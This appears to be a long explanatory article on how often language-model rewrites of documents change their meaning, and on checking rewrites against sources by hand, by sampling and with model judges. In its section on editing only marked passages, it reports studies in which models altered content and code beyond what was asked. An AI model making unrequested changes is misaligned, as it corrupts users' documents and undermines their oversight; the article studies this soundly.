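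*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to measuring how often rewrites are faithful. A model rewrote single claims from scientific papers with an instruction to preserve their meaning. Four researchers judged 282 of the rewrites and found 81.8% consistent with the original. The share ranged from 74.5%, when the rewrite was meant to make the claim more convincing to reviewers, to 90.0%, when the model only inserted one decorative word, such as "noteworthy".

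The annotators agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but not on which claims had changed. Their kappa was only 0.25, but kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same, because it measures only agreement beyond chance. Two people who each marked a random 82% of the claims "consistent" would already agree on 70% of them. Gwet's AC1, which is better suited to such lopsided answers, was 0.71.

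People might disagree about some changes. For example, the original claim was that 46.6% of participants had finished primary school, and a more cautious rewrite made the figure "approximately 46.6%". The rewrite turns an exact figure into an estimate, but few readers would act differently because of it.

The share of changed claims may be lower than 18% for ordinary polishing, because the annotators didn't judge the rewrites that only corrected grammar or improved fluency. In a separate test, grammar and fluency rewrites had little effect on 11 models' answers about whether a table or figure supported each claim.

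Wu and colleagues' model rewrote one sentence at a time and had to keep each sentence's meaning, while Abdulhai and colleagues' models worked from a whole essay and an expert's suggestions for improving it. Step 4 of the procedure is closer to the first task.

### Twenty edits in a row

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) presents DELEGATE-52, a test by Microsoft researchers that measures the damage to a document when nobody checks it between edits. The test uses edits that a model can undo, so the researchers didn't need a correct answer for each one. In one task, the model splits an organisation's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order in a new session. A perfect model would reproduce the original accounts, so any difference in content is damage.

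Ten of these round trips make 20 interactions. If s is the original document and sₖ is the version after k interactions, the score is

score(k) = similarity(s, sₖ),

where 100% means that nothing of substance has changed. A program breaks each document into its parts before comparing them. For a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg costs nothing, but changing it to 800 g costs a lot.

The researchers tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, fiction, subtitles and crystallography. The table gives the scores of the three strongest models and an older one.

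| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The three strongest models lost an average of 25%, and the average across all 19 was about 50%. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the models preserved almost perfectly.

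The losses didn't compound evenly. Claude 4.6 Opus kept 94.2% after one round trip. If every round trip had preserved the same share of what was left, it would have kept

0.942¹⁰ ≈ 0.55,

or 55%, after ten. It actually kept 73.1%.

One reason is probably that the damage was concentrated in some runs. In about half of Claude 4.6 Opus's runs, at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more, and these large failures accounted for 86% of its total loss. An average falls more slowly when losses are concentrated like this. If half the documents lose nothing and the other half keep 88.4% in each round trip, the average is again 94.2% after one round trip, but about 65% after ten.

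Several clean rounds of redrafting are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be clean. Early scores were also a poor guide to later ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions (91.5% and 91.1%), but GPT 5 ended at 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 at 64.1%. Checking that every section is still there would not be enough either, because although the weaker models mostly deleted content, the strongest ones mostly altered it, which leaves a document that looks complete.

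These tasks are more demanding than polishing prose. In each one, the model reorganises or converts much of the document and then has to reverse the change exactly, whereas a request for clearer wording can leave the figures and the order alone. Laban and colleagues found that restructuring a whole document was harder for models than making local edits. The models also had several related files they didn't need, and nobody corrected a mistake before the next edit.

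Redrafting prose over several rounds is still risky. The models did worse on recipes and fiction than on code, and a score based on ingredients and steps could easily stay the same when "may" changes to "does".

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026) describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test, not a measure of how well people's work turns out. It adds that finished products can reduce the damage by checking their own output. This is plausible, but Microsoft sells such products, and the note gives no measurements of them.

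Nobody seems to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for the models that have since replaced these. The newer models probably do better, given that OpenAI's improved from 14.7% (GPT 4o) to 71.5% (GPT 5.4) in 16 months. However, *DocOps* (July 2026) tested AI agents that edit documents in their original file formats and found that their performance still fell substantially when tasks had more steps that depended on one another and the agents had to preserve the document's structure.

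### Changing only the marked passages

Laban and colleagues found that four GPT models did worse when given basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. Such tools might be expected to reduce the damage, because a model can change one sentence in place instead of writing out the whole document again. After 20 interactions, the models scored about 6 points lower on average with the tools than without them. GPT 5.4 scored 68.3% with the tools, down from 71.5%.

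The tools allowed small changes but didn't require them. GPT 5.4 wrote out files directly about as often as it edited them with code, and the other three models relied on code even less. The models also had to read two to five times as much text when they used the tools, and long inputs tend to make models less accurate.

*Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) proposes a stricter method for editing configuration files, which hold a program's settings. The model proposes only a setting's new value, and ordinary software inserts it, so the rest of the file cannot change. The paper accepts that a strong model rewrites whole files faithfully most of the time, but it found models at every capability level unreliable at writing diffs, which are lists of changes for software to apply. Someone editing a memo can use the same method by pasting in the model's new sentence themselves.

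Pasting is impractical if the model edits the file directly, but a better instruction may still help. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) measured how much models changed code beyond what the task needed. It used edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The table compares a generic prompt with a more explicit one. Lower numbers mean fewer unnecessary changes.

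| Model | Generic prompt | Explicit prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.060 | 0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.075 | 0.059 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.395 | 0.226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.159 |

All four models solved slightly more of the problems with the explicit prompt. The newer Claude model made slightly more unnecessary changes than the older one with either prompt, so newer models don't always edit more sparingly. Edits to code are much easier to check than edits to prose, because a programmer can run tests to find out whether they broke something.

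Giving the model less text at a time also helps. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 kept 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 59.9% of those of about 10,000. When Laban and colleagues removed files irrelevant to the task, the model's score in the main test rose from 71.5% to 77.8%.

A passage can be too short, though. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had small models rephrase hospital notes either whole or in chunks of about 150 words. When Llama 3.1 8B rephrased long notes whole, the results contained only 31% of the original facts, compared with 79% when it worked in chunks. But chunking lowered the share of the model's statements that the original supported from 90% to 87%, because a model that sees one chunk sometimes guesses at context that is in another. These figures come from a small sample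 judged by another model.

A reasonable compromise is to show the model the paragraphs on either side and the relevant entries from the claim list, but ask it to reword only the marked passage. For example, the model needs to see the sentence about the three staging runs to rewrite the memo's remark about run 2, but it should leave that sentence unchanged.

### Passing a text from model to model

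Sometimes nobody sees the intermediate drafts, as when one program summarises a report and another turns the summary into a briefing. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested an extreme version of this, modelled on the game of telephone. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a text and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They then gave the output to a fresh session with the same instruction, and continued this way for 100 steps. They ran each chain 100 times.

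One text was a 195-word news article about library renovations, in which they had marked 26 details. On average, only 8.8 survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. Some kinds of detail lasted much longer than others:

- The name of the city survived in every chain, and the name of the council in half of them.
- Dates survived 35% of the time and the result of the council's vote 30%.
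- Percentages, quotations and hedges survived less than a quarter of the time. Half of the hedges were gone after a single step.

The city's name lasted through more rounds of redrafting than people's names, which lasted longer than the hedges and most of the evidence. A reader of the final draft would know where the renovations were happening, but would seldom learn how many residents supported them or that a councillor thought the budget was likely to rise.

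The final texts still had an embedding similarity of about 0.78 to the original, although two-thirds of the details were missing.

Much of the loss follows from the instruction, since a request for "the important parts" is a request for a summary, and the final texts were only about 50 words long. The order of the losses is more informative than their number, because the hedges disappeared early while the statements they qualified often remained.

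Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, with the same facts but different levels of certainty. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a certainty scale from 0 to 10 and all ended near 4.4, so the cautious ones became more confident and the confident ones more cautious. This is consistent with Belem and colleagues' study, in which heavily hedged X-ray sentences became more certain over five paraphrases. Repeated rewriting would probably make a tentative memo more confident too, and might make an advertisement more cautious.

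A balanced text about data privacy described three competing views, but after 100 steps an average of only 0.91 views were still recognisable. The original text also included a statement that each approach involved trade-offs, but only 59% of the final texts still mentioned any. Later versions tended to present a framework, often as a numbered list, instead of reporting what different people thought. The researchers identified each view by its keywords, so they may have missed some that survived in other words.

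Persuasive arguments lasted longer than weak ones when they were in the same text. In chains that began with four arguments about housing or a campus speaker, about 25% of the stronger arguments' content survived, compared with 14% of the weaker arguments' content. When each argument had its own chain, there was little difference in how much survived.

An earlier study suggests these losses don't depend on a request to summarise. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small models translated texts from English into another language and back 100 times. One news story was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, it was about a small car that had received compensation for a collision with a rock, followed by an explosion. Translation through French did much less damage.

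The models also rephrased 30 news articles repeatedly, and the articles became steadily less accurate even though the models were told to preserve the full meaning. In the translation test, stricter instructions and a lower temperature both reduced the losses. This result is about facts in general, whereas Belem and colleagues' opposite result was about certainty.

Liu and colleagues found milder effects over five rounds of rephrasing. The rewritten hospital notes remained about as useful for predicting whether a patient would be readmitted, but became progressively less useful for assigning detailed diagnosis codes. Redrafting a technical document may likewise keep its general message but lose the details that an engineer needs.

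Few people will rewrite a memo 100 times, but the hedges in the news article disappeared in fewer than 100 steps. Readers may not notice such losses. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that people rated texts from the end of the chains as more credible and more polished than the originals, although they remembered fewer of the facts and saw less balance. Approval from colleagues who have read only the latest draft is therefore weak evidence that it still matches the source.

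## Checking a rewrite against its source

Checking a rewrite takes two searches, because a rewrite can pass either one and fail the other. Searching the source for each statement in the rewrite catches additions, and searching the rewrite for each claim on the source's claim list catches omissions.

### The check in two directions

1. Number the statements in the rewrite, and beside each one copy the source words that support it. A statement with no such words is an addition.
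2. Go down the claim list and write beside each claim the number of the statement that expresses it. A claim with no number is an omission.
3. For each matched pair, compare the scope, the expressed certainty and the speaker.
4. Mark or delete the additions, put back any omission that changes what the rest means, and return distorted claims to the source's wording.

The tempting rewrite of the buffer memo was "The new buffer cuts timeouts by 40% and should be enabled for larger customers before the March release." In step 1, the checker finds no additions, because the memo has a passage about each half of the sentence. In step 2, the checker finds that five of the memo's seven claims are missing. In step 3, the checker finds that "cuts timeouts by 40%" is broader and more certain than the memo's report of three runs, and that it presents the buffer as the cause. The rewrite also gives only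 one meaning of the memo's ambiguous "It should be on".

If you deliberately leave a claim out of a summary, it helps to write "left out on purpose" beside that claim, so that the next person to check doesn't have to make the decision again.

Automatic checks often test whether the source supports the rewrite, but not whether the rewrite leaves anything out. *Faithful by Design* (2026) used a small program to score 1,800 model-written summaries of clinical trials. For each sentence, the program estimated the probability that the trial record implied it. A summary's faithfulness score was the share of its sentences with a probability above 0.5. Like the score in the cancer study, this one ignores omissions. The program also scores each sentence as a whole, so a sound claim and a distorted one in the same sentence get the same result.

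### Google's error scheme

Guidroz and colleagues needed a number for faithfulness when they built the simplification system for Google's comprehension trial. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro split each original into claims, match each claim with an excerpt of the rewrite, and list any claims in the rewrite that matched nothing in the original. It then looked for eight kinds of error, each with a weight:

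| Category | Error | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Information loss | The whole claim is missing | 2 |
| Information loss | The claim is less specific | 1 |
| Information loss | A nuance or connotation is missing | 2 |
| Information gain | The rewrite adds something false | 4 |
| Information gain | The rewrite adds something off topic | 1 |
| Distortion | The claim becomes false | 4 |
| Distortion | Significant loss of fidelity | 3 |
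| Distortion | Minor loss of fidelity | 1 |

The error score is the sum of the weights divided by 10. For the tempting rewrite, it works out like this:

| Claim in the memo | In the rewrite | Error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The buffer was on in three staging runs | Absent | Missing | 2 |
| 2. Timeouts were about 40% down | "cuts timeouts by 40%" | Significant distortion | 3 |
| 3. Run 2 had the older firmware | Absent | Missing | 2 |
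| 4. Run 2 may not count | Absent | Missing | 2 |
| 5. Priya thinks it is the cache | Absent | Missing | 2 |
| 6. "It" should be on for the larger customers | "should be enabled for larger customers" | Minor distortion | 1 |
| 7. Only if load is similar | Absent | Missing | 2 |

The weights add up to 14, so the score is 1.4.

Several of these judgements are debatable. The loss of "three staging runs" could count as lost specificity (1) instead of a missing claim, and claims 3 and 4 could count as one claim, since the firmware matters only as the reason for the doubt. With both changes, the score falls to 1.1. A stricter scorer could mark claim 2 as false (4), because "cuts" is wrong if the buffer isn't the cause, and could treat choosing one reading of claim 6 as a significant distortion (3). With only these two changes, the score would be 1.7.

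The designers also chose the weights, which Guidroz and colleagues describe as based on "subjective judgement". The weights affected how the team ranked versions of the simplifying model's instructions, because each version's score was its average readability, on a scale from 1 to 10, minus its average error score. One extra point of readability offset five missing claims, so a version that gained a point by dropping four claims from every text would have ranked higher.

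The scheme is better suited to its original purpose than to judging a single memo. It was developed on texts averaging 62 words, almost exactly the length of the memo. The total isn't adjusted for length, so long documents will score worse. The score also doesn't reflect how a claim will be used. A version of the memo that lost only "if load is similar" would score 0.2, although that condition could determine whether an engineer should turn the buffer on. The score is useful for comparing two rewrites of the same source. When deciding whether to approve one, it is better to ask whether any error in it would change what the reader does.

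### What a sample of claims can show

Checking every claim in a long document takes hours, so people check a few and hope that the rest are similar. Suppose a share p of the claims in a rewrite are wrong. If someone checks n of them, chosen at random, the probability of finding no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after a clean sample:

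p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Claims checked, with no errors found | Error rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If a checker finds no errors in thirty claims, the true error rate could still be one in ten. If the checker finds one error, the rate could be as high as about 15%. These limits assume that the checker recognises every error. A tired reader who notices only half of the errors, and finds none in the thirty claims, can rule out only rates above 19%.

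The sample has to be random, because errors can cluster in one part of a document and checking only the first 30 claims could miss them. A sample of the rewrite's statements can't reveal omissions, so checking for those requires a separate sample from the claim list.

A sample measures a rate and is a poor way to find one particular error. If a specification has 600 claims and the rewrite gets one of them dangerously wrong, a random 30 has a 5% chance of including it. Someone should therefore check every claim if:

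- a single error could hurt someone or cost a lot, as with a dose, a pressure limit or a contract term
- the rewrite will replace the source, so that nobody will look at the original again
- the rewrite is short enough for this to take a few minutes, as with the memo's seven claims.

In other cases, a reasonable compromise is to check every number, unit, negative, condition and recommendation, then check a sample of the rest. Sampling alone is most useful for someone who wants to know how well one set of instructions works across hundreds of rewrites.

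A full check is much more practical when each sentence links to its source passage. At the speeds Guan measured, checking 300 claims takes 45 minutes with these links and more than two and a half hours without them.

### Who should check

| Checker | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The source's author | A wrong reading of an ambiguous passage, a wrong guess about a missing fact | Gaps that their own knowledge fills |
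| A specialist who didn't write it | Implausible values, a condition that matters more than it looks | What the author privately meant |
| An outsider with the claim list | Omissions, changed hedges, sentences that still make no sense | A technical term that is slightly wrong |
| The model that wrote the rewrite | Some slips, if asked about one claim at a time | Misreadings that it repeats |
| A model from another developer | Some of the first model's errors | Errors that models have in common |
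| Search and compare functions | Any change to a number, name or quoted phrase | Whether a change of wording alters the meaning |

No study described here compares all of these, so the table is partly a matter of judgement.

Only the author can say what "it" refers to in the memo, so an outsider can only confirm that a rewrite gives both readings. The author may also know details the memo should have included, such as which customers are "larger". Only Priya can confirm what she thinks. If she says the memo got her view wrong, the memo needs correcting, but the rewrite is still faithful to it.

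The author is a worse judge of whether the rewrite is clear, because they already know what it is supposed to mean. They can test this by giving the rewrite to a colleague who hasn't seen the source and asking what they would do next. If the answer surprises the author, there is a problem with either the rewrite or the source.

Technical writers already divide the work in a similar way. In *Look Before You Prompt, and After* (2026), a study of people who write software tutorials, participants checked a model's output against their own expertise and against official documentation or the developers' descriptions, and also ran the code. One participant used the time saved on writing to do more checking. Most documents can't be checked by running code, though someone with the test logs could confirm the memo's counts.

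### Models as judges

A model can carry out both searches in seconds, but the detectors described in the section on unsupported statements often missed real errors. Newer judges do better, but they still make too many mistakes to be the final check.

In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a person labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries as faithful, unfaithful or unclear, without seeing the models' verdicts. The verdicts of the most accurate model, Qwen3-32B, differed from the person's labels on 10–14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and those of the least accurate, Llama 3.1 8B, differed on up to 29%. At Qwen3-32B's rate, a model would give two or three wrong verdicts on a 20-sentence rewrite, though some of the differences may be the single annotator's mistakes.

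High agreement can also hide a judge's most important failure, which is missing inaccurate descriptions. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts with the researchers' own on 105 descriptions of a model's work. The judge called all 105 faithful, so it agreed with the researchers on the 102 accurate descriptions (97%) and missed all three inaccurate ones.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) has a similar result for short machine-written readouts of a coding model's goals. People rejected 8 of the 130 readouts. GPT-5 agreed with people's verdicts 94% of the time but rejected only one of those 8, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 6. Samples with three and eight errors are far too small to estimate a rate, but they do show that a judge can score well by approving nearly everything when most texts are faithful.

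Before relying on a model to check a rewrite, it helps to know what share of real errors it catches. Anyone can estimate this roughly by changing ten claims in a copy of the rewrite (removing a "may", swapping two figures, dropping a condition) and counting how many of the changes the model reports. If it finds only five, its approval of the real rewrite is weak evidence that the rewrite is accurate. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so this test probably overestimates the share of real errors the model catches.

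Researchers who want a dependable judge put in much more work than this, and more than anyone would do for one memo. For *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), they labelled 540 texts by hand to tune the judge's instructions and another 108 for further testing. They then compared Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and chose Kimi for its balance of agreement and cost.

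### Why a second model can repeat the first one's errors

Using a second model to check a rewrite works well only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It found that models' errors were correlated, more strongly if the models shared a developer or architecture, or were individually accurate. So when a strong model has written the text, the strongest judge available may also be the most likely to share its errors. Google's scheme had this weakness because it used one Gemini model to judge another's work.

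Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on the loss. The errors of their ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation. For ten judges, it gives 10 ÷ 2.89, or about 3.5, which is also the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better when the evidence didn't support that.

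Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how well language models and two commercial "decision models" grade against written criteria. One vendor warns that its product may read scope and negation too literally. The language models had instructions to watch for both problems, yet they made nearly all of the same errors that this product made confidently. The study couldn't determine whether the cause was shared training habits, unclear criteria or something else.

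A second model used to check a rewrite should be asked for evidence rather than a verdict. It should come from a different developer than the first model, work in a new conversation, and receive the source, the claim list and the rewrite with a request such as "For each statement in the rewrite, copy the source words that support it. Then list every claim that the rewrite leaves out or changes." Searching the source will show whether the copied words appear in it. Anything the second model flags is worth a look, but a person still needs to check the rewrite even if the model flags nothing.

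### Having a model repair the errors

Some systems also let a model correct what it finds. Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025), in *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, tested a loop of this kind on news summaries with known errors:

1. A critic scores the summary's faithfulness from 1 to 5.
2. If the score is below 5, an editor identifies the faulty words, the type of error or both, and rewrites the summary.
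3. The critic scores the new version, and the loop continues until it awards a 5 or the editor has made five attempts.

The same model filled both roles in separate sessions. When Lee and colleagues ran both roles in a single session, the editor changed far fewer of the faulty summaries. Most summaries passed within four rounds, and further rounds improved them.

With Llama 3.3 70B, the editor changed 98.6% of the unfaithful summaries in one collection. This "editing success rate" counts every changed summary, whether or not the change was correct. One automatic measure of faithfulness rose from 2.43 to 3.64, while two others barely changed (0.795 to 0.803, and 0.374 to 0.392). The critic's balanced accuracy was about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Since the loop stops when the critic accepts the summary, any error the critic fails to detect will remain. Lee and colleagues give examples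 of final summaries that are still wrong.

Another approach repairs errors as the text is being written, before later passages can build on them. *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy, 2026) applies it to scripts in which a host and an expert discuss a document. A small model trained for the purpose checks each turn, and the writing model must rewrite any flagged turn using only facts stated in the document.

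GPT-4o's scripts improved from 4.2 to 4.4 out of 5 on documents like those used in training, and from 4.0 to 4.4 on other kinds. GPT-4o scored these scripts itself, and in a separate test its ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with people's. When Qwen2.5-72B scored GPT-4o's scripts, they improved from 4.1 to 4.5 and from 3.9 to 4.4. The checker's F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, was 67% for unfaithful turns and 80% for faithful ones.

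Repairs can also remove content. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the scripts, its faithfulness on the familiar kinds of document rose by 0.1, but its coverage of the main points fell from 3.8 to 3.5. The simplest way to make a doubtful sentence faithful is to say less, so the claim list needs rechecking after every repair.

### Editors that flag new information

A chat window is a poor place to check a rewrite, because the model returns a whole new draft and the reader has to find the changes. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 64 professionals, in which 17% copied the model's new version in full. Most merged the changes by hand, and about 60% used an outside tool such as a search engine to check new information.

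Their alternative was InkSync, an experimental editor in which the model proposes separate edits inside the document. Each edit consists of the exact words to replace, the new words and a mark showing whether the edit adds information. If the document doesn't contain the words to replace, InkSync discards the edit. It protects against errors in three stages:

- **Warn:** edits that add information carry a visible warning.
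- **Verify:** the writer can open suggested web searches before accepting an edit.
- **Audit:** a second person can later trace every piece of model-written text that is still in the document.

In the first study, 28% of 200 edited documents had minor factual errors and 12% had major ones. In the second, the verification stage led people to accept 44% fewer inaccurate edits, and auditing caught up to 73% of inaccurate edits. The participants were customising e-mails with models that are now long out of date.

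InkSync's warnings would help little with the buffer memo. Deleting "so it may not count" would trigger no warning because it adds no information. The model that writes an edit also labels whether it is new, and may not label "cuts" as a new claim. The web searches for support would find nothing about this buffer.

Later designs fill some of these gaps. *TreeWriter* (2026) shows the original text beside the proposed version and highlights every difference, so deletions are as visible as additions. It changes nothing until the writer confirms, and it keeps old versions. *PaperTrail* (2026), which answers questions about research papers, links the claims in an answer to evidence in the papers, and a bar shows how many of the papers' relevant claims the answer includes. This comes closest to a check in both directions. *CoWriter* (2026) instructs its model to flag any claim that no source supports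 to the writer, instead of quietly attaching a citation, and to object when someone's paragraph has been rewritten several times without their approval.

An "Accept" button can defeat all of this if people press it without reading. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) describes the problem as a ratio:

amplification = information in the system's output ÷ information in the user's input.

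When a writer accepts a rewritten page with one click, the ratio of changed text to writer input is very high. The paper proposes designs that require the writer to contribute more to each change, and conjectures that this will keep them aware of what is changing. Typing each new sentence into the memo by hand has the same effect, and for three sentences it takes little work.

### Publishing the rewrite

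A general label such as "AI-generated" did not protect people from errors in the memory experiment, so a published rewrite should come with something more specific:

- a link to the source, or a copy of it
- a statement that a model wrote or edited the text
- the readings and questions that are still open
- the name of the person who checked it, and what they checked.

Some institutions go further and restrict the practice itself. On 20 March 2026, volunteer editors of the English Wikipedia accepted a much stricter rule on model-written text, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The previous rule prohibited only generating new articles from scratch (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite article content,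 with two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, if a person reviews them and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one for translation, under separate rules.

The guideline's stated reason is that models can go beyond the request and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the text. The wording of the exception has varied. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted a version a week later that allows only "basic copyedits", so editors should read the current page before relying on the exception.

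Where Wikipedia still allows large language models, it asks editors to name the model in the edit summary and holds them fully responsible for the result, according to its information page on the subject. The German-language Wikipedia had adopted its own ban in February. It still permits machine translation, research and the use of AI to detect errors, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

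The two conditions on refinements suit a company memo just as well. A person reviews every change, and the model adds nothing of its own unless the addition is marked. A company doesn't need to copy the ban itself, which was designed for an encyclopedia that volunteers maintain.

### A faithful rewrite of the buffer memo

Someone could send the version below before the author has answered any questions. The memo and the checker's name are both invented.

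> In three staging runs with the new buffer on, timeouts fell by about 40%, from 50 per thousand requests to 30, 24 and 36. Run 2 had the older firmware, so it may not count. [Not in the memo: without run 2, the falls were 40% and 28%, an average of 34%.] Priya thinks [the reason for the fall] is the cache. The memo ends: "It should be on for the larger customers before the March release, if load is similar." [Questions for the author: Is "it" the buffer or the cache? Is this a recommendation or a prediction? Does "similar" mean similar to the load in the staging runs or to the load now? Which customers are "larger"?] A language model drafted this version from the attached memo, and Tom Webb checked all seven claims against the memo.

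The rewrite keeps all seven claims, including their scope, how certain they are and who made them. It scores 0 under Google's scheme, unless a scorer objects to the added average. It is about twice as long as the memo and still doesn't give the reader a decision, because the memo doesn't contain one.

Suppose the author replies that "it" is the buffer, that they are recommending it, that "similar" means similar to the staging runs, and that "larger" means more than 500 users. They also confirm that Priya was talking about the fall in timeouts. The final version can then be short:

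> I recommend turning on the new buffer before the March release for customers with more than 500 users, if their load is similar to that in our staging runs. Those three runs had about 40% fewer timeouts with the buffer on (30, 24 and 36 per thousand requests, against 50 before). Run 2 used the older firmware, so it may not count. Priya thinks the cache caused the drop.

This is 14 words longer than the memo. It needs no brackets, because the author supplied the missing facts.
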